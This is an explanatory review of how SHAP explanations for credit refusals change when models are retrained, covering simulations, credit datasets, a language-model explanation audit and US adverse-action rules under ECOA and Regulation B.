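They also compared importance rankings across 50 repeated runs, using a rank correlation in which 1 means identical rankings. The average rank correlation fell from 0.972 with uncorrelated inputs to 0.952 at ρ = 0.95 for a conventionally tuned model, and from 0.955 to 0.927 for a single model with about 15,000 trees. Overfitting probably explains part of the larger model's poor result, because it also predicted less accurately and its rankings were less reproducible even with uncorrelated inputs.

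New data and new training seeds contributed about equally to changes in feature importance in an experiment by Caraker and colleagues. At ρ = 0.9, they trained models with every combination of seven data samples and seven seeds. The seeds, which also affected the choice of model settings, accounted for 41% of the variance in feature importance, and the data for 38%. The rest came from interactions and noise.

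How large the lead becomes is less certain. *The Attribution Impossibility* derives a formula from a simplified account of boosting, in which the input split first gets 1/(1 - ρ²) times the attribution of its rival. The table compares that formula with the ratio of split counts in models of 100 trees:

| | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.10 | 1.33 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
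| One split per tree | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Trees 3 levels deep | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Trees 6 levels deep | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| Trees 10 levels deep | 2.23 | 2.25 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

The formula overstates the ratio by a factor of about four to eight at ρ = 0.95 and understates it for deep trees at low correlation. The theorem about rankings does not depend on this formula, because it requires only two models with opposite rankings, not a large gap in either.

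### Lasso, random forests and neural networks

The Lasso is a form of linear regression that penalises the total size of the coefficients, which pushes some of them to zero. *The Attribution Impossibility* treats it as the extreme case, in which the model keeps one input from a correlated group and drops the others, so the ratio of the kept input's attribution to a dropped one's is infinite. This is an idealisation, because the Lasso often keeps both of two inputs that matter if they are only moderately correlated. The Lasso also usually has a single solution on fixed data, so retraining with a new seed changes nothing, but retraining on a slightly different set of records can change which input it keeps.

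A random forest trains each tree independently on a random sample of the records, so one tree's errors do not carry over to another. Interchangeable inputs should therefore receive almost equal attributions once the forest has enough trees. Caraker and colleagues argue this informally but do not test it. A letter that lists the inputs in order of attribution could still change, because nearly equal attributions can easily switch order. Caraker and colleagues cite Hwang and others, who similarly found in a 2026 study that the top feature can keep changing even when SHAP values barely change in size.

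Neural networks start from random weights, and different starting points can lead to different uses of the same inputs. *The Attribution Impossibility* compares neural networks with boosted trees on a public breast cancer dataset, whose 30 inputs make 435 pairs. For 87% of the pairs with neural networks and 37% with boosted trees, the order of importance reversed in more than 10% of the retrained models. The SHAP method for the networks relies on sampling, so sampling noise could have caused some of the difference. But in 20 SHAP runs on one fixed network, only 11% of pairs changed order that often, so most of the instability came from retraining. The 37% for boosted trees is somewhat inflated because each run also used different test records, and it fell to 23% when the test records were fixed.

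### How often two features trade places

The flip rate is the share of retrained models that rank two features in the less common order, so its maximum is 50%. It depends on how large the gap between the two attributions is on average, and on how much that gap varies from one retraining to the next. If Δ is the average gap, σ is its standard deviation over retrainings, and the gap roughly follows a bell curve, then

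$$\text{flip rate} \approx \Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. The formula gives the chance that the gap falls below zero, which reverses the order.

In the four-group loan model, debt had a global importance of 0.10 and income 0.075, a gap of 0.025. Suppose this is also the average gap over many retrainings, with a standard deviation of 0.075. Then Δ/σ is 0.33 and the flip rate is 37%. Two independently retrained models disagree if exactly one of them has the less common order, which happens 2 × 0.37 × 0.63, or 47%, of the time. Explanations from a bank's old and new models would therefore rank debt and income differently almost as often as if each order were random, even though debt is more important on average.

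*The Attribution Impossibility* checks the formula on 1,325 pairs of correlated features from six datasets:

| Δ/σ | Pairs | Predicted flip rate | Observed flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 674 | 40% | 18% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 261 | 23% | 23% |
| 1 to 1.28 | 99 | 13% | 15% |
| 1.28 to 1.96 | 63 | 5% | 5% |
| 1.96 to 3 | 115 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 3 or more | 113 | 0% | 0% |

The formula works well except at the lowest ratios, where it predicts more than twice as many flips as occurred. About half of all the pairs fall in that band. One possible cause is features that the models hardly use. Their attributions are all close to zero and may tie exactly, which gives a low ratio without producing flips. The paper describes a similar effect in an image dataset. It calls the formula conservative because it predicts too many flips, but this also makes the formula a poor estimate of how many explanations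 will change.

The bell curve is a reasonable approximation for boosted trees on the breast cancer data, where a standard test found no clear departure from it for 412 of the 435 pairs. It is a bad approximation for the Lasso if an input's coefficient is sometimes zero and sometimes large. In that case, retraining the model many times and counting is better.

Unequal outcome frequencies and missing data, as well as correlation, can widen the spread. In one simulation with 20 pairs of correlated features, 7 pairs were unstable when the two outcomes were equally common, and all 20 were unstable when one outcome was five times as common as the other. This matters in lending, where defaults are usually much rarer than repayments. In another simulation, deleting 10% of the values at random raised the number of unstable pairs from 12 of 20 to all 20.

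### What collinearity does to a linear model

In ordinary linear regression, it is possible to calculate the effect of correlation exactly. Suppose a model has two standardised inputs with correlation ρ, and a developer fits it to *n* records whose noise has variance *s*². The variance of the difference between the two estimated coefficients is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\beta_a - \hat\beta_b) = \frac{2s^2}{n(1-\rho)}$$

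At ρ = 0.9, the variance of the difference between the two coefficients is ten times as large as for uncorrelated inputs, so the developer would need ten times as many records to estimate the difference equally well. The sum of the coefficients has variance 2*s*²/(*n*(1 + ρ)), which falls as the correlation rises. Most predictions depend mainly on this sum when the inputs move together, so a linear model's predictions can stay almost the same after retraining on new data while its coefficients change considerably.

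Suppose two inputs have true coefficients of 5.25 and 4.75, the noise has a standard deviation of 10, and the bank has 1,000 records. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the estimated difference between the coefficients has a standard deviation of 0.45 across fresh samples, and the estimates reverse the true order in 13% of samples. If the correlation between the inputs is 0.9, the standard deviation rises to 1.41 and the order reverses in 36% of samples. The global SHAP ranking changes with the coefficients, because in a linear model each standardised input's average absolute attribution is proportional to the size of its coefficient.

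Retraining an ordinary regression model changes its attributions only when there are new records, because the same data always gives the same answer. Linear models are easy to read, but their explanations can still change with retraining.

### High correlation is not enough

Two highly correlated features can still keep their order when a model is retrained, if one is clearly more important. In the breast cancer data, two measures of tumour size have a correlation of 0.98 and a flip rate of 48%. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, has a flip rate of only 2% because its features differ in importance. A bank that looked only at correlations would flag many pairs whose order rarely changes.

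It is less clear how different two features' effects have to be for their order to stay consistent. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports simulations in which two features have known effects on the outcome. At ρ = 0.7, the flip rate fell from about 50% for equal effects to zero once the effects differed by 0.2. At ρ = 0.9, it was still 48% for a difference of 0.2 and reached zero only at 1.0. But another simulation in the paper, also at ρ = 0.9, found no flips for differences of 0.2 or more. The paper does not reconcile these results. They all show that a larger difference makes the order more consistent, but they do not establish a threshold that a bank could use.

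### Training without randomness

Some training procedures are not random. When the researchers set XGBoost, a popular gradient boosting program, to use every record and every input for each tree, all 50 seeds gave identical rankings.

As with a fixed seed, attributions repeat only until the data or the procedure changes. In a further test, the researchers fixed the seed to remove randomness from training, then trained 50 models on different 80% samples of the records. The order of 45 pairs was unstable, compared with 67 when the data were fixed and the training was random. A lender that adds new repayment records each quarter faces a similar situation, although its successive datasets probably overlap more than these samples did.

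### Would conditional SHAP help?

Conditional SHAP is a proposed solution. It fills in an unknown input using only applicants who share the known values, as the formula in the first section did. The two versions of SHAP give different attributions when inputs are correlated. In the four-group loan model, income and debt were unrelated, so both versions would have given the same attributions.

When inputs *a* and *b* are identical, conditional SHAP removes the problem. Knowing either input determines the other, so all three models get attributions of -5 and -5. But suppose the correlation is 0.9, and people with *b* = -1 have an average *a* of -0.9, and vice versa. For the same applicant, 10*a* now gets -5.5 for *a* and -4.5 for *b*, while 10*b* gets -4.5 and -5.5. The gap between the two attributions has shrunk from 10 to 1, but their order still depends on the model, so a letter that gives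 only the top reason would still change.

This version is also less faithful to the model. The model 10*a* never uses *b*, yet *b* gets almost half the attribution because it carries information about *a*. A bank that listed *b* as a reason would be naming an input the model did not use.

*The Attribution Impossibility* uses the same swapping argument to extend its theorem to conditional SHAP for features that have equal effects on the outcome and equivalent positions in the network of causes. If their effects differ enough, conditional SHAP can rank them consistently, but in the paper's simulations standard SHAP became consistent at the same difference in effects. This comparison is weak evidence because, as the paper notes, the software mode it used does not compute conditional SHAP exactly.

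### From global rankings to individual reasons

The theorem and most of the measurements concern global attributions, whereas a refusal letter requires local ones. The theorem's logic also applies to local attributions, since a fixed list of reasons cannot agree with two models that order one applicant's attributions in opposite ways. But an unstable global ranking does not show that models disagree in this way about any particular applicant.

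The paper argues that local rankings are on average at least as unstable as global ones, because averaging over people smooths out some of the variation between models. This assumes that the variation between models is roughly independent of the variation between people, and that averaging leaves the gap between the two attributions unchanged. The second assumption may not hold for an individual.

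In a linear model, retraining can change the global ranking of features without changing an applicant's main reason, or the reverse. Suppose retraining changes a model from 6*a* + 4*b* to 4*a* + 6*b*, which reverses the global ranking. For an applicant with *a* = -1 and *b* = -3, the attributions of *a* and *b* go from -6 and -12 to -4 and -18, so *b* is the main reason both times. If retraining instead changes the model to 5.5*a* + 4.5*b*, *a* stays first globally. But for an applicant with *a* = -1 and *b* = -1.3, the attributions go from -6 and -5.2 to -5.5 and -5.85, so the main reason changes from *a* to *b*.

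### Earlier impossibility results

An older theorem about SHAP sounds similar but concerns a single trained model. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues examine what such a model's attributions reveal about how it would respond to a change in one input. Their theorem covers methods, including SHAP, that have two properties. The attributions must add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, and when a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each attribution must depend only on that input's own function.

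The theorem states that, for a sufficiently flexible class of models, no method that uses only such attributions is guaranteed to do better than random guessing at telling whether raising an input would raise or lower the score. The proof constructs two models that behave in opposite ways near the applicant. It then adjusts each model far from the applicant, where the baseline cases lie, until both give the same attribution, so someone who sees only the attribution cannot tell the models apart.

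The four-group loan model shows how an attribution can mislead in this way. An applicant with a lower income and low debt scores 0.70, and would score the same with a higher income. But with the average applicant as the baseline, SHAP gives this applicant's income an attribution of -0.075, because income affects the scores of applicants with heavy debts.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained neural networks on real data and found that SHAP did little better than guessing at this task. Local methods such as LIME could do better on simple tabular data. One can answer the question directly by repeatedly changing the input and rerunning the model.

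*The Attribution Impossibility* describes the earlier result by Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that the two properties "cannot coexist". This is wrong, since SHAP has both. Bilodeau and colleagues hold the model fixed, while Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads compare models. Neither problem implies the other, so a bank that never changed its model could still mislead applicants about what would raise their scores.

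*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to separate features can fail even for very simple functions with only one group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for attributions to groups of features, which suggests that a bank may be able to explain the joint effect of income and debt even when it cannot reliably divide that effect between them.

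## How often do the stated reasons change in practice?

In published experiments on credit, the share of refused applicants whose main reason depends on the training run ranges from zero to 43%. Most studies measure global rankings of features instead, and several find them very consistent. The results depend on the data, what the researchers changed between training runs, and what they counted as a change.

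### Simulated refusals

*The Attribution Impossibility* reports the most direct test. The researchers simulated 10,000 loan applications with eight inputs. Five were kinds of income (salary, bonus, overtime, commission and equity) with a correlation of 0.7, and the other three were uncorrelated. They trained 25 XGBoost models and compared the reasons for 6,602 refusals. For 43.2% of the refused applicants, the main reason depended on which model was used, and for 71.8% the top two reasons were unstable.

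The 43.2% appears to count an applicant as affected if even one of the 25 models gives a different main reason from the others. Two models picked at random would disagree about that applicant only 8% of the time if exactly one model differs from the rest, but 52% of the time if the models split 13 to 12. The paper does not report how the models split, so the average chance that one retraining changes an applicant's main reason can't be calculated exactly, but it must be below 43% and could be as low as 3.5%.

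Some of these changes would also leave the letter unchanged, because a bank may use the same sentence for both reasons. The most common swap, which affected 10.8% of refused applicants, was between salary and bonus, and a bank could describe both as "income too low".

In another of the paper's simulations, the correlated inputs were income and debt-to-income ratio. The share of stated reasons that changed between models was 20% at a correlation of 0.3, zero at 0.5 to 0.7, and 28% at 0.9. The paper says the two inputs kept their order at moderate correlations because they differed enough in importance, but it does not explain why they would differ more there than at 0.3. These shares are probably lower than the 43.2% partly because there were fewer similar inputs. Five kinds of income make ten pairs that can swap order, compared with the single pair in this simulation.

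### Credit datasets

The paper also looks at global rankings in four credit datasets, one of them simulated:

| Data | Size | XGBoost models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 borrowers, 20 inputs | 5 | Job type and owning a telephone had a flip rate of 40% |
| Taiwanese card defaults | 10,000 accounts, 23 inputs | 25 | Correlated pairs had an average flip rate of 4% after averaging over models; one pair of monthly bills had 16% |
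| Simulated borrowers | 10,000 borrowers, 5 inputs | 25 | Income and debt-to-income ratio had a flip rate of 8%; credit score and years in work had 12% |
| Lending Club | 32,581 loans, 22 inputs | Not stated | None of the three correlated pairs was unstable |

The German figure means that two of the five models disagreed with the other three. Neither input was among the four most important, which were the state of the applicant's current account and the loan's length, size and purpose. A wider test on the same data found 47 unstable pairs out of 190. That test probably overstates the effect of retraining, because the researchers changed the test records as well as the seed. Doing the same in the breast cancer test gave 37% instead of 23%.

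Among the simulated borrowers, income and debt-to-income ratio had a correlation of 0.99, but their order of importance reversed in only 8% of models. That is less often than in the paper's opening example, where each comes first in about half of 20 retrainings. Income and credit score, with a correlation of 0.98, never changed order because one was clearly more important.

The Lending Club result has the same explanation. An applicant's age and the length of their credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age contributes about three times as much to the predictions. The test covered only pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5, so it would have missed any reversal between less correlated inputs.

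*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) describes a larger experiment on all 30,000 Taiwanese accounts. The researchers trained 100 XGBoost models with the same settings and different seeds. The models were almost equally good at separating defaulters from other customers, scoring between 0.774 and 0.781 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers compared the global SHAP rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and close to 0 when many rankings have nothing in common.

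Over all 79 inputs, W was 0.98. For the five most important inputs, it was 0.93. The customer's credit limit ranked first in 96 models and second in the other four. But for the six inputs whose ranks varied most, all of moderate importance, W was only 0.34. One of them, which records whether the customer was using revolving credit in a particular month, ranked from 15th to 61st.

The paper recommends extra testing before a bank cites moderately important inputs in letters to customers. Leaving them out would be a mistake, because an input that matters little on average can still be the main reason for a particular refusal. Part of the variation may also come from how the researchers prepared the data. They turned each category of each month's payment status into a separate input, so a bank that combined these into "payment history" would probably see fewer changes in the stated reasons.

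### A survey of 77 datasets

*The Attribution Impossibility* trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate above 10%. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

A dataset counts toward the 68% if it has even one unstable pair, and datasets with more features have more pairs. The paper calls 68% a conservative estimate because 20 models often fail to detect a pair whose true flip rate is only slightly above 10%. But chance can also push the estimate up. With 20 models, a pair with a true flip rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the 10% threshold. If a dataset had 30 such pairs and they varied independently, at least one would cross it about 90% of the time. The survey is good evidence that some reversals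 are common, but it does not show that 68% of datasets would produce unreliable reasons for individual decisions.

The paper also reports that six of nine healthcare-related datasets were affected, although two of the nine are about chemical biodegradation and software defects, not healthcare. The paper does not say which six were affected, so the number of affected medical datasets is between four and six out of seven. In a separate test on individual pairs, 27 of 78 were unstable in heart disease data and 15 of 45 in diabetes data. All of these datasets are tables of measurements, and studies of medical images use different methods.

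On the breast cancer data, XGBoost had 162 unstable pairs out of 435, and two other popular boosting programs, LightGBM and CatBoost, had similar numbers (183 and 160). The attribution method made a bigger difference. In one comparison, 41% of pairs were unstable with SHAP and 91% with permutation importance, which measures how much worse a model predicts when the values of one input are shuffled.

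### Rare defaults and unequal losses

About 22% of customers in the Taiwanese data defaulted. Defaults are much rarer in many loan portfolios, which appears to make explanations less consistent. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* cites a study of UK residential mortgages by Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan (2024), in which SHAP explanations became significantly less consistent as defaults became rarer.

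It also cites Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit (2025), who studied cost-sensitive credit models, which weight each mistake by the money at stake, so missing a default on a large loan counts for more than missing one on a small loan. SHAP explanations of these models also became substantially less consistent as defaults became rarer. The simulation with correlated features in the previous section had a similar result. A bank with few defaults therefore shouldn't assume that its explanations will be as consistent as those in public datasets where a fifth of borrowers default.

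### Highly consistent explanations

Some models give much the same explanations after retraining. Uddin (2026), in *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?*, trained four kinds of model to detect fraud in 590,540 card payments. Each was trained with three seeds on the same data, and Uddin compared their attributions on 2,000 later payments. The table shows Kendall's W for the 30 most important inputs, and the average rank correlation of attributions for individual payments between the main model and each of the other two:

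| Model | Kendall's W, global ranking | Rank correlation, individual payments |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 0.951 | 0.965 and 0.972 |
| XGBoost | 0.907 | 0.929 and 0.932 |
| Transformer (another neural network for sequences) | 0.858 | 0.876 and 0.895 |
| Graph neural network (uses links between payments) | 0.826 | 0.824 and 0.793 |

These results are useful because they cover individual explanations as well as global rankings. They also show that a neural network can be more consistent than boosted trees, the opposite of the result on the breast cancer data. But the LSTM was the least accurate of the four models at detecting fraud, and XGBoost was clearly the most accurate, so a bank might have to give up accuracy to get more consistent explanations.

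The measurement method can change the conclusion. An earlier version of Uddin's study, which used a different attribution method and definition of stability, reported that LSTM attributions were unstable. The current version withdraws that finding. XGBoost's explanations also held up well when the model was retrained but poorly when the inputs changed slightly. When Uddin added 1% noise to the continuous inputs, about two of the ten leading inputs in a typical XGBoost explanation changed, while the neural networks' lists stayed almost the same.

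### Switching to a different kind of model

Changing the training procedure can mean replacing one kind of model with another, as when a bank moves from logistic regression, a linear model that estimates a probability, to boosted trees. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how much this changes explanations, using 24 public datasets, three seeds, four tree-based models and a logistic regression. It kept only the test cases for which all five models gave the same yes-or-no prediction, about 68% of the total, and compared the SHAP rankings of each pair of models.

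This produced 93,510 comparisons. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of them. The correlation averaged 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. In 76.8% of comparisons the models differed on at least one of the three most important features, and in 8.0% they had none of the three in common.

A further experiment added neural networks:

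| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.83 | 7% |
| Two tree-based models | 0.72 | 10% |
| Two neural networks | 0.55 | 34% |
| Linear and tree-based | 0.53 | 40% |
| Linear and neural | 0.51 | 47% |
| Tree-based and neural | 0.51 | 49% |

The explanations from two neural networks matched each other only slightly more than they matched those from a different kind of model. For a bank that uses neural networks, retraining may therefore change explanations almost as much as switching to another kind of model would.

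The difference between trees and linear models arises partly because trees can represent interactions. In the four-group loan model, income matters only for people with heavy debts. A linear model without an added interaction term has to give income the same effect on its score whatever the applicant's debts, so it divides the score among the inputs differently even when it makes the same decision as a tree. Thackshanaramana presents a theorem that the gap between trees and linear models disappears only if the true relationship has no interactions or the two kinds of model can represent the same functions. A curved effect of a single input, such as a risk that is highest for the youngest and oldest borrowers, could plausibly cause a gap too.

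The size of the gap is uncertain. Two models can refuse the same applicant but give quite different scores, and because attributions divide the score among the inputs, they can differ even when the decision is the same. The study also used an exact version of SHAP for the trees and a sampling version for the logistic regression, which may have added to the disagreement. When Thackshanaramana repeated the comparison with LIME on five datasets, the gap in rank correlation was 0.08 instead of 0.26, although LIME may hide real differences because it fits a straight-line formula to every model.

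Thackshanaramana also concludes that randomness in training explains none of the disagreement, because XGBoost models with different seeds had a rank correlation of exactly 1. This is probably because the models used XGBoost's default settings, which involve no random sampling, so the seed has no effect. The test does not show that explanations would stay the same after retraining with random sampling or new data.

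*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) gives an example from lending. It appears to use the same 32,581 loans as the Lending Club test, in which no correlated pair was unstable. In its logistic regression, an earlier default on the applicant's credit record had one of the largest coefficients. In its more complex model, which combines four boosted-tree models and a neural network, an earlier default ranked 16th of 17 inputs. The complex model relied instead on the lender's own loan grade, which Pratama and Tseng say already reflects past defaults. A letter based on the complex model would hardly ever mention an earlier default, even though the default affected the decision through the grade.

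### Explanations written by a language model

Some developers pass attributions to a language model and ask it to write the explanation in plain English. In August 2026 Pratama and Tseng published an audit of such a system, built on the same complex model. The system went through four steps:

1. It computed SHAP and LIME attributions for the applicant.
2. It rescaled the two sets and averaged them.
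3. It gave the language model the four inputs with the largest averages, along with the applicant's details and some general information about the model.
4. It asked for two or three sentences on how these factors changed the risk.

The audited applicant was 34, earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The credit model put the risk of default at 94%. The written explanation listed the applicant's age, income and loan purpose as factors that increased the risk, but in the attributions all three reduced it. Age was also not among the four main inputs. The explanation omitted the size of the loan, which had by far the largest attribution and is the obvious concern when someone asks to borrow a full year's income.

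Pratama and Tseng suggest that the language model relied on general assumptions about credit, such as that business ventures are risky, instead of the numbers it received. They had set it to always choose the most likely next word, so the same prompt would always produce the same text, including the same error.

The researchers acknowledge that this is one case, not an estimate of how often such errors happen. The language model, Microsoft's phi-2, is small and dates from 2023, so current models may do better. Still, the audit shows that a fluent explanation can contradict the attributions behind it, and that prompt instructions do not reliably prevent this. Software could have caught all three faults by comparing the text with the attributions.

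Pratama and Tseng partly blame unstable signs in the attributions. Across 100 applicants scored by one fixed model, income had its more common sign in only 53% of cases, which they compare to a coin flip. But with an average baseline, a low income should usually raise the estimated risk and a high income should lower it, so a sensible model could produce a nearly even split. The 53% figure is not evidence that the sign for any one applicant is unreliable, or that it would change on retraining.

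Their comparison of attribution methods is more worrying for this design. The SHAP and LIME lists of the ten most important inputs overall had eight in common, but the order differed considerably, and LIME's top input ranked 11th under SHAP. Averaging two such lists and keeping the top four can produce a ranking that neither method supports. Retraining could then change which four inputs the language model receives, and the model may also make mistakes in describing them.

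### Why the measures give different impressions

Suppose a model has ten inputs that rank in the same order for every applicant. On retraining, the top two trade places half the time and the other eight never move. The usual measures would describe this model as follows:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average rank correlation between two retrained models | 0.994 |
| Share of feature pairs with a flip rate above 10% | 2% (1 of 45) |
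| Flip rate of the top two inputs | 50% |
| Chance that two retrained models give different main reasons | 50% |
| Share of applicants for whom at least one of 25 models gives a different main reason | Almost 100% |

Rank correlation gives a swap at the top of a ranking no more weight than a swap at the bottom, and a single swap in a long list hardly affects it. A validator who saw only the rank correlation would therefore think the explanations were almost perfectly consistent, even though an applicant's main reason would depend on chance. For the same reason, a W of 0.98 over 79 inputs is compatible with large changes in the middle of the ranking.

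Kendall's W also depends on the number of models. If *m* models rank the same inputs without ties, the average rank correlation between two of them is

$$\bar{r} = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1}$$

Uddin's W of 0.951 for three LSTMs corresponds to an average correlation of 0.93. For the six least consistent inputs in the Taiwanese data, a W of 0.34 across 100 models corresponds to an average correlation of 0.33, which is weak but real agreement. With only three models, the same W would correspond to about 0.01, or practically no agreement.

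Two figures are comparable only if they use the same measure, both cover global rankings or both cover individual explanations, and come from similar changes to the model. Even then, the number of inputs, the rarity of the outcome and the number of models trained can affect the result. For a refused applicant, the most relevant figure is the chance that retraining the model once changes the reasons in the letter but not the decision. None of these studies reports that figure for a real lender.

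### Little evidence from working systems

The researchers trained all of these models themselves, mostly on public or simulated data. The Taiwanese accounts date from 2005. Uddin's data come from real card payments, but the explanations are for fraud alerts rather than loan refusals, and an analyst usually reads them.

Most of the experiments also change only the seed, whereas a bank usually retrains because it has new data. One experiment in *The Attribution Impossibility* imitates repeated updates by retraining a model 50 times on simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, adding 5% noise each time. The rank correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.65 by the tenth round and 0.18 by the 31st, then recovered to 0.42 by the 50th. However, accumulating noise makes the data steadily worse, which new repayment records normally would not do.

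Real systems could be more or less consistent than these experiments suggest. Banks may remove highly correlated inputs before training, and using one stock sentence for several inputs hides some changes. But a routine update can bring new borrowers, new inputs and new settings at once, and defaults may be much rarer than in the public data. A lender could measure this for its own model by counting how many of last year's refusal letters would change under the new version.

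## What must a US lender's reasons for refusal satisfy?

A US lender that refuses credit must disclose its main reasons, which must be specific and accurately describe what the lender considered or scored. No federal rule on these reasons requires them to stay the same when the lender retrains its model. If the old model relied mainly on income and the new one relies mainly on debt, the lender must name debt when it uses the new model to refuse someone, even if nothing about the applicant has changed.

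### The duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is a federal law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out the details. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over writing the regulation from the Federal Reserve Board in July 2011, and also publishes an official interpretation of it. After an adverse action, such as refusing an application, a lender must either give the applicant its reasons or tell them of their right to ask for them (Federal Reserve Board, 2011).

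The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires a lender to send an adverse action notice within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The statement of reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". A lender cannot just cite its internal standards or tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. The duty also covers business loans, though companies with revenues above $1 million get written reasons only if they ask.

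The official interpretation, in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It also settles several practical questions:

- The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- It must give the actual reason even if the applicant may not see the connection with creditworthiness. The example is "age of automobile".
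- It need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.
- If one fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact.
- If a computer scores the application and a person then reviews it, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed.

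Several faulty explanations from earlier sections would probably break these rules. A letter based on a global ranking can name an input that was not a principal reason for a particular applicant's refusal. The written explanation that Pratama and Tseng audited left out the input with the largest attribution. Conditional SHAP can assign almost half the attribution to an input that the model never uses, but the stated reasons must relate only to factors that the system scored. In the lending model that relied on the lender's own loan grade, giving "loan grade too low" as the reason would be much like telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. The lender would probably have to trace the grade back to facts such as an earlier default.

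Grouping inputs can make reasons more consistent when a model is retrained, but the requirement that reasons be "specific" limits how broad the groups can be. Describing both salary and bonus as "income" seems safe, but "credit profile" is probably too vague.

### Reasons for a credit score are separate

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) also requires a lender that relies on outside information, such as a credit report, to disclose this. The lender must identify the company that supplied the report, as PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes. An applicant refused because of their rental history therefore has different rights depending on where the lender got the record.

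A lender that used a credit score must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it (or five, if the number of credit inquiries is one of them). The CFPB interprets ECOA's duty to give reasons for the refusal as not satisfied by disclosing these factors. For example, an applicant's high card balances may have lowered their score, but the lender may have refused the loan mainly because their income was low.

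An applicant can therefore receive two lists of reasons from two models. When the lender retrains its model, the reasons for the refusal may change but the key factors behind the credit score will not. When the scoring company updates its model, both lists may change, because the lender uses the credit score as an input.

### Does any text require the same reason after retraining?

Because the reasons must describe the factors "actually" scored, they have to come from the model that made the decision. If a lender refuses the same person twice using different models, it can give a different reason each time and both can be accurate.

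The CFPB's 2014 edition of the official interpretation requires lenders to revalidate scoring systems that use an applicant's age as a predictive factor. They must do this often enough to meet professional statistical standards, and adjust the systems if they no longer predict risk soundly. This is a test of predictive accuracy, and the interpretation has no similar test for explanations.

Retraining a model can cause compliance problems. If a lender's notice tells a refused applicant only that they can request reasons, the lender must answer any request made within 60 days of the notice, and it has 30 days to reply. It may therefore have to give reasons up to 90 days after the notice. If it has retrained its model by then, running the application through the new version could give reasons that had nothing to do with the refusal.

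Lenders generally keep application records for 25 months, but a lender with a computerised system need not keep a copy of each notice if it can regenerate the information in good time. To recalculate the reasons, it would need the old model and baseline, plus the random seed if the explanation method uses sampling. Saving the reasons when it first sends them is simpler.

The rules require a lender to give the principal reasons for a refusal, but not to list them in order of importance. The content of a notice that gives four reasons therefore changes only when a different factor enters the top four. The earlier figure of 43.2% for simulated refusals counts only changes in the main reason, so it includes people whose notice would still have listed the same four factors and leaves out people for whom only the fourth factor changed. A lender checking its own notices should compare the whole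 set of reasons.

Nothing in the regulation prevents a lender from giving both income and debt as reasons when their attributions are nearly equal.

### How a lender may choose the principal reasons

The official interpretation describes two acceptable ways to select reasons from a credit score. They date from 1982, when lenders typically used scorecards that gave an applicant points for each factor and added them up. In both methods, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and names the factors with the largest shortfalls. One method uses the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if it produces results "substantially similar" to either.

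Suppose the pass mark is 140 points and an applicant scores 20, 35 and 40 points on three factors, for a total of 95:

| | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 20 | 35 | 40 | 95 |
| Average just above the pass mark | 45 | 50 | 48 | 143 |
| Shortfall | 25 | 15 | 8 | 48 |
| Average of all applicants | 35 | 55 | 44 | 134 |
| Shortfall | 15 | 20 | 4 | 39 |

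Factor 1 is the main reason under the first method, but factor 2 is the main reason under the second. A lender that discloses only one reason could comply by giving either.

The answer can also change without retraining. The interpretation allows the lender to calculate the averages while developing the system or while using it. If the lender updates them as new applications arrive, a stronger group of applicants could change which shortfall is largest, even though the scorecard and the applicant's points stay the same.

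### What this means for SHAP baselines

On a scorecard, these shortfalls are SHAP values with the sign reversed. The total is a sum of separate points, so revealing a factor changes the expected total by the same amount whatever else is known. If *s* is the applicant's points on factor *i* and the bar marks the average over the reference group, then

$$\phi_i = s_i - \bar{s}_i$$

The two official methods are equivalent to the common version of SHAP, each with a different baseline, although they came 35 years before SHAP. They are not, in general, equivalent to conditional SHAP. The interpretation accepts both baselines and does not rank one above the other.

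Gradient-boosted trees do not give each factor its own points, so a lender cannot apply the official methods to them directly. It can use SHAP values instead and treat this as a "substantially similar" method, but the interpretation does not define how similar the results must be, such as whether they must match for every applicant or only for most.

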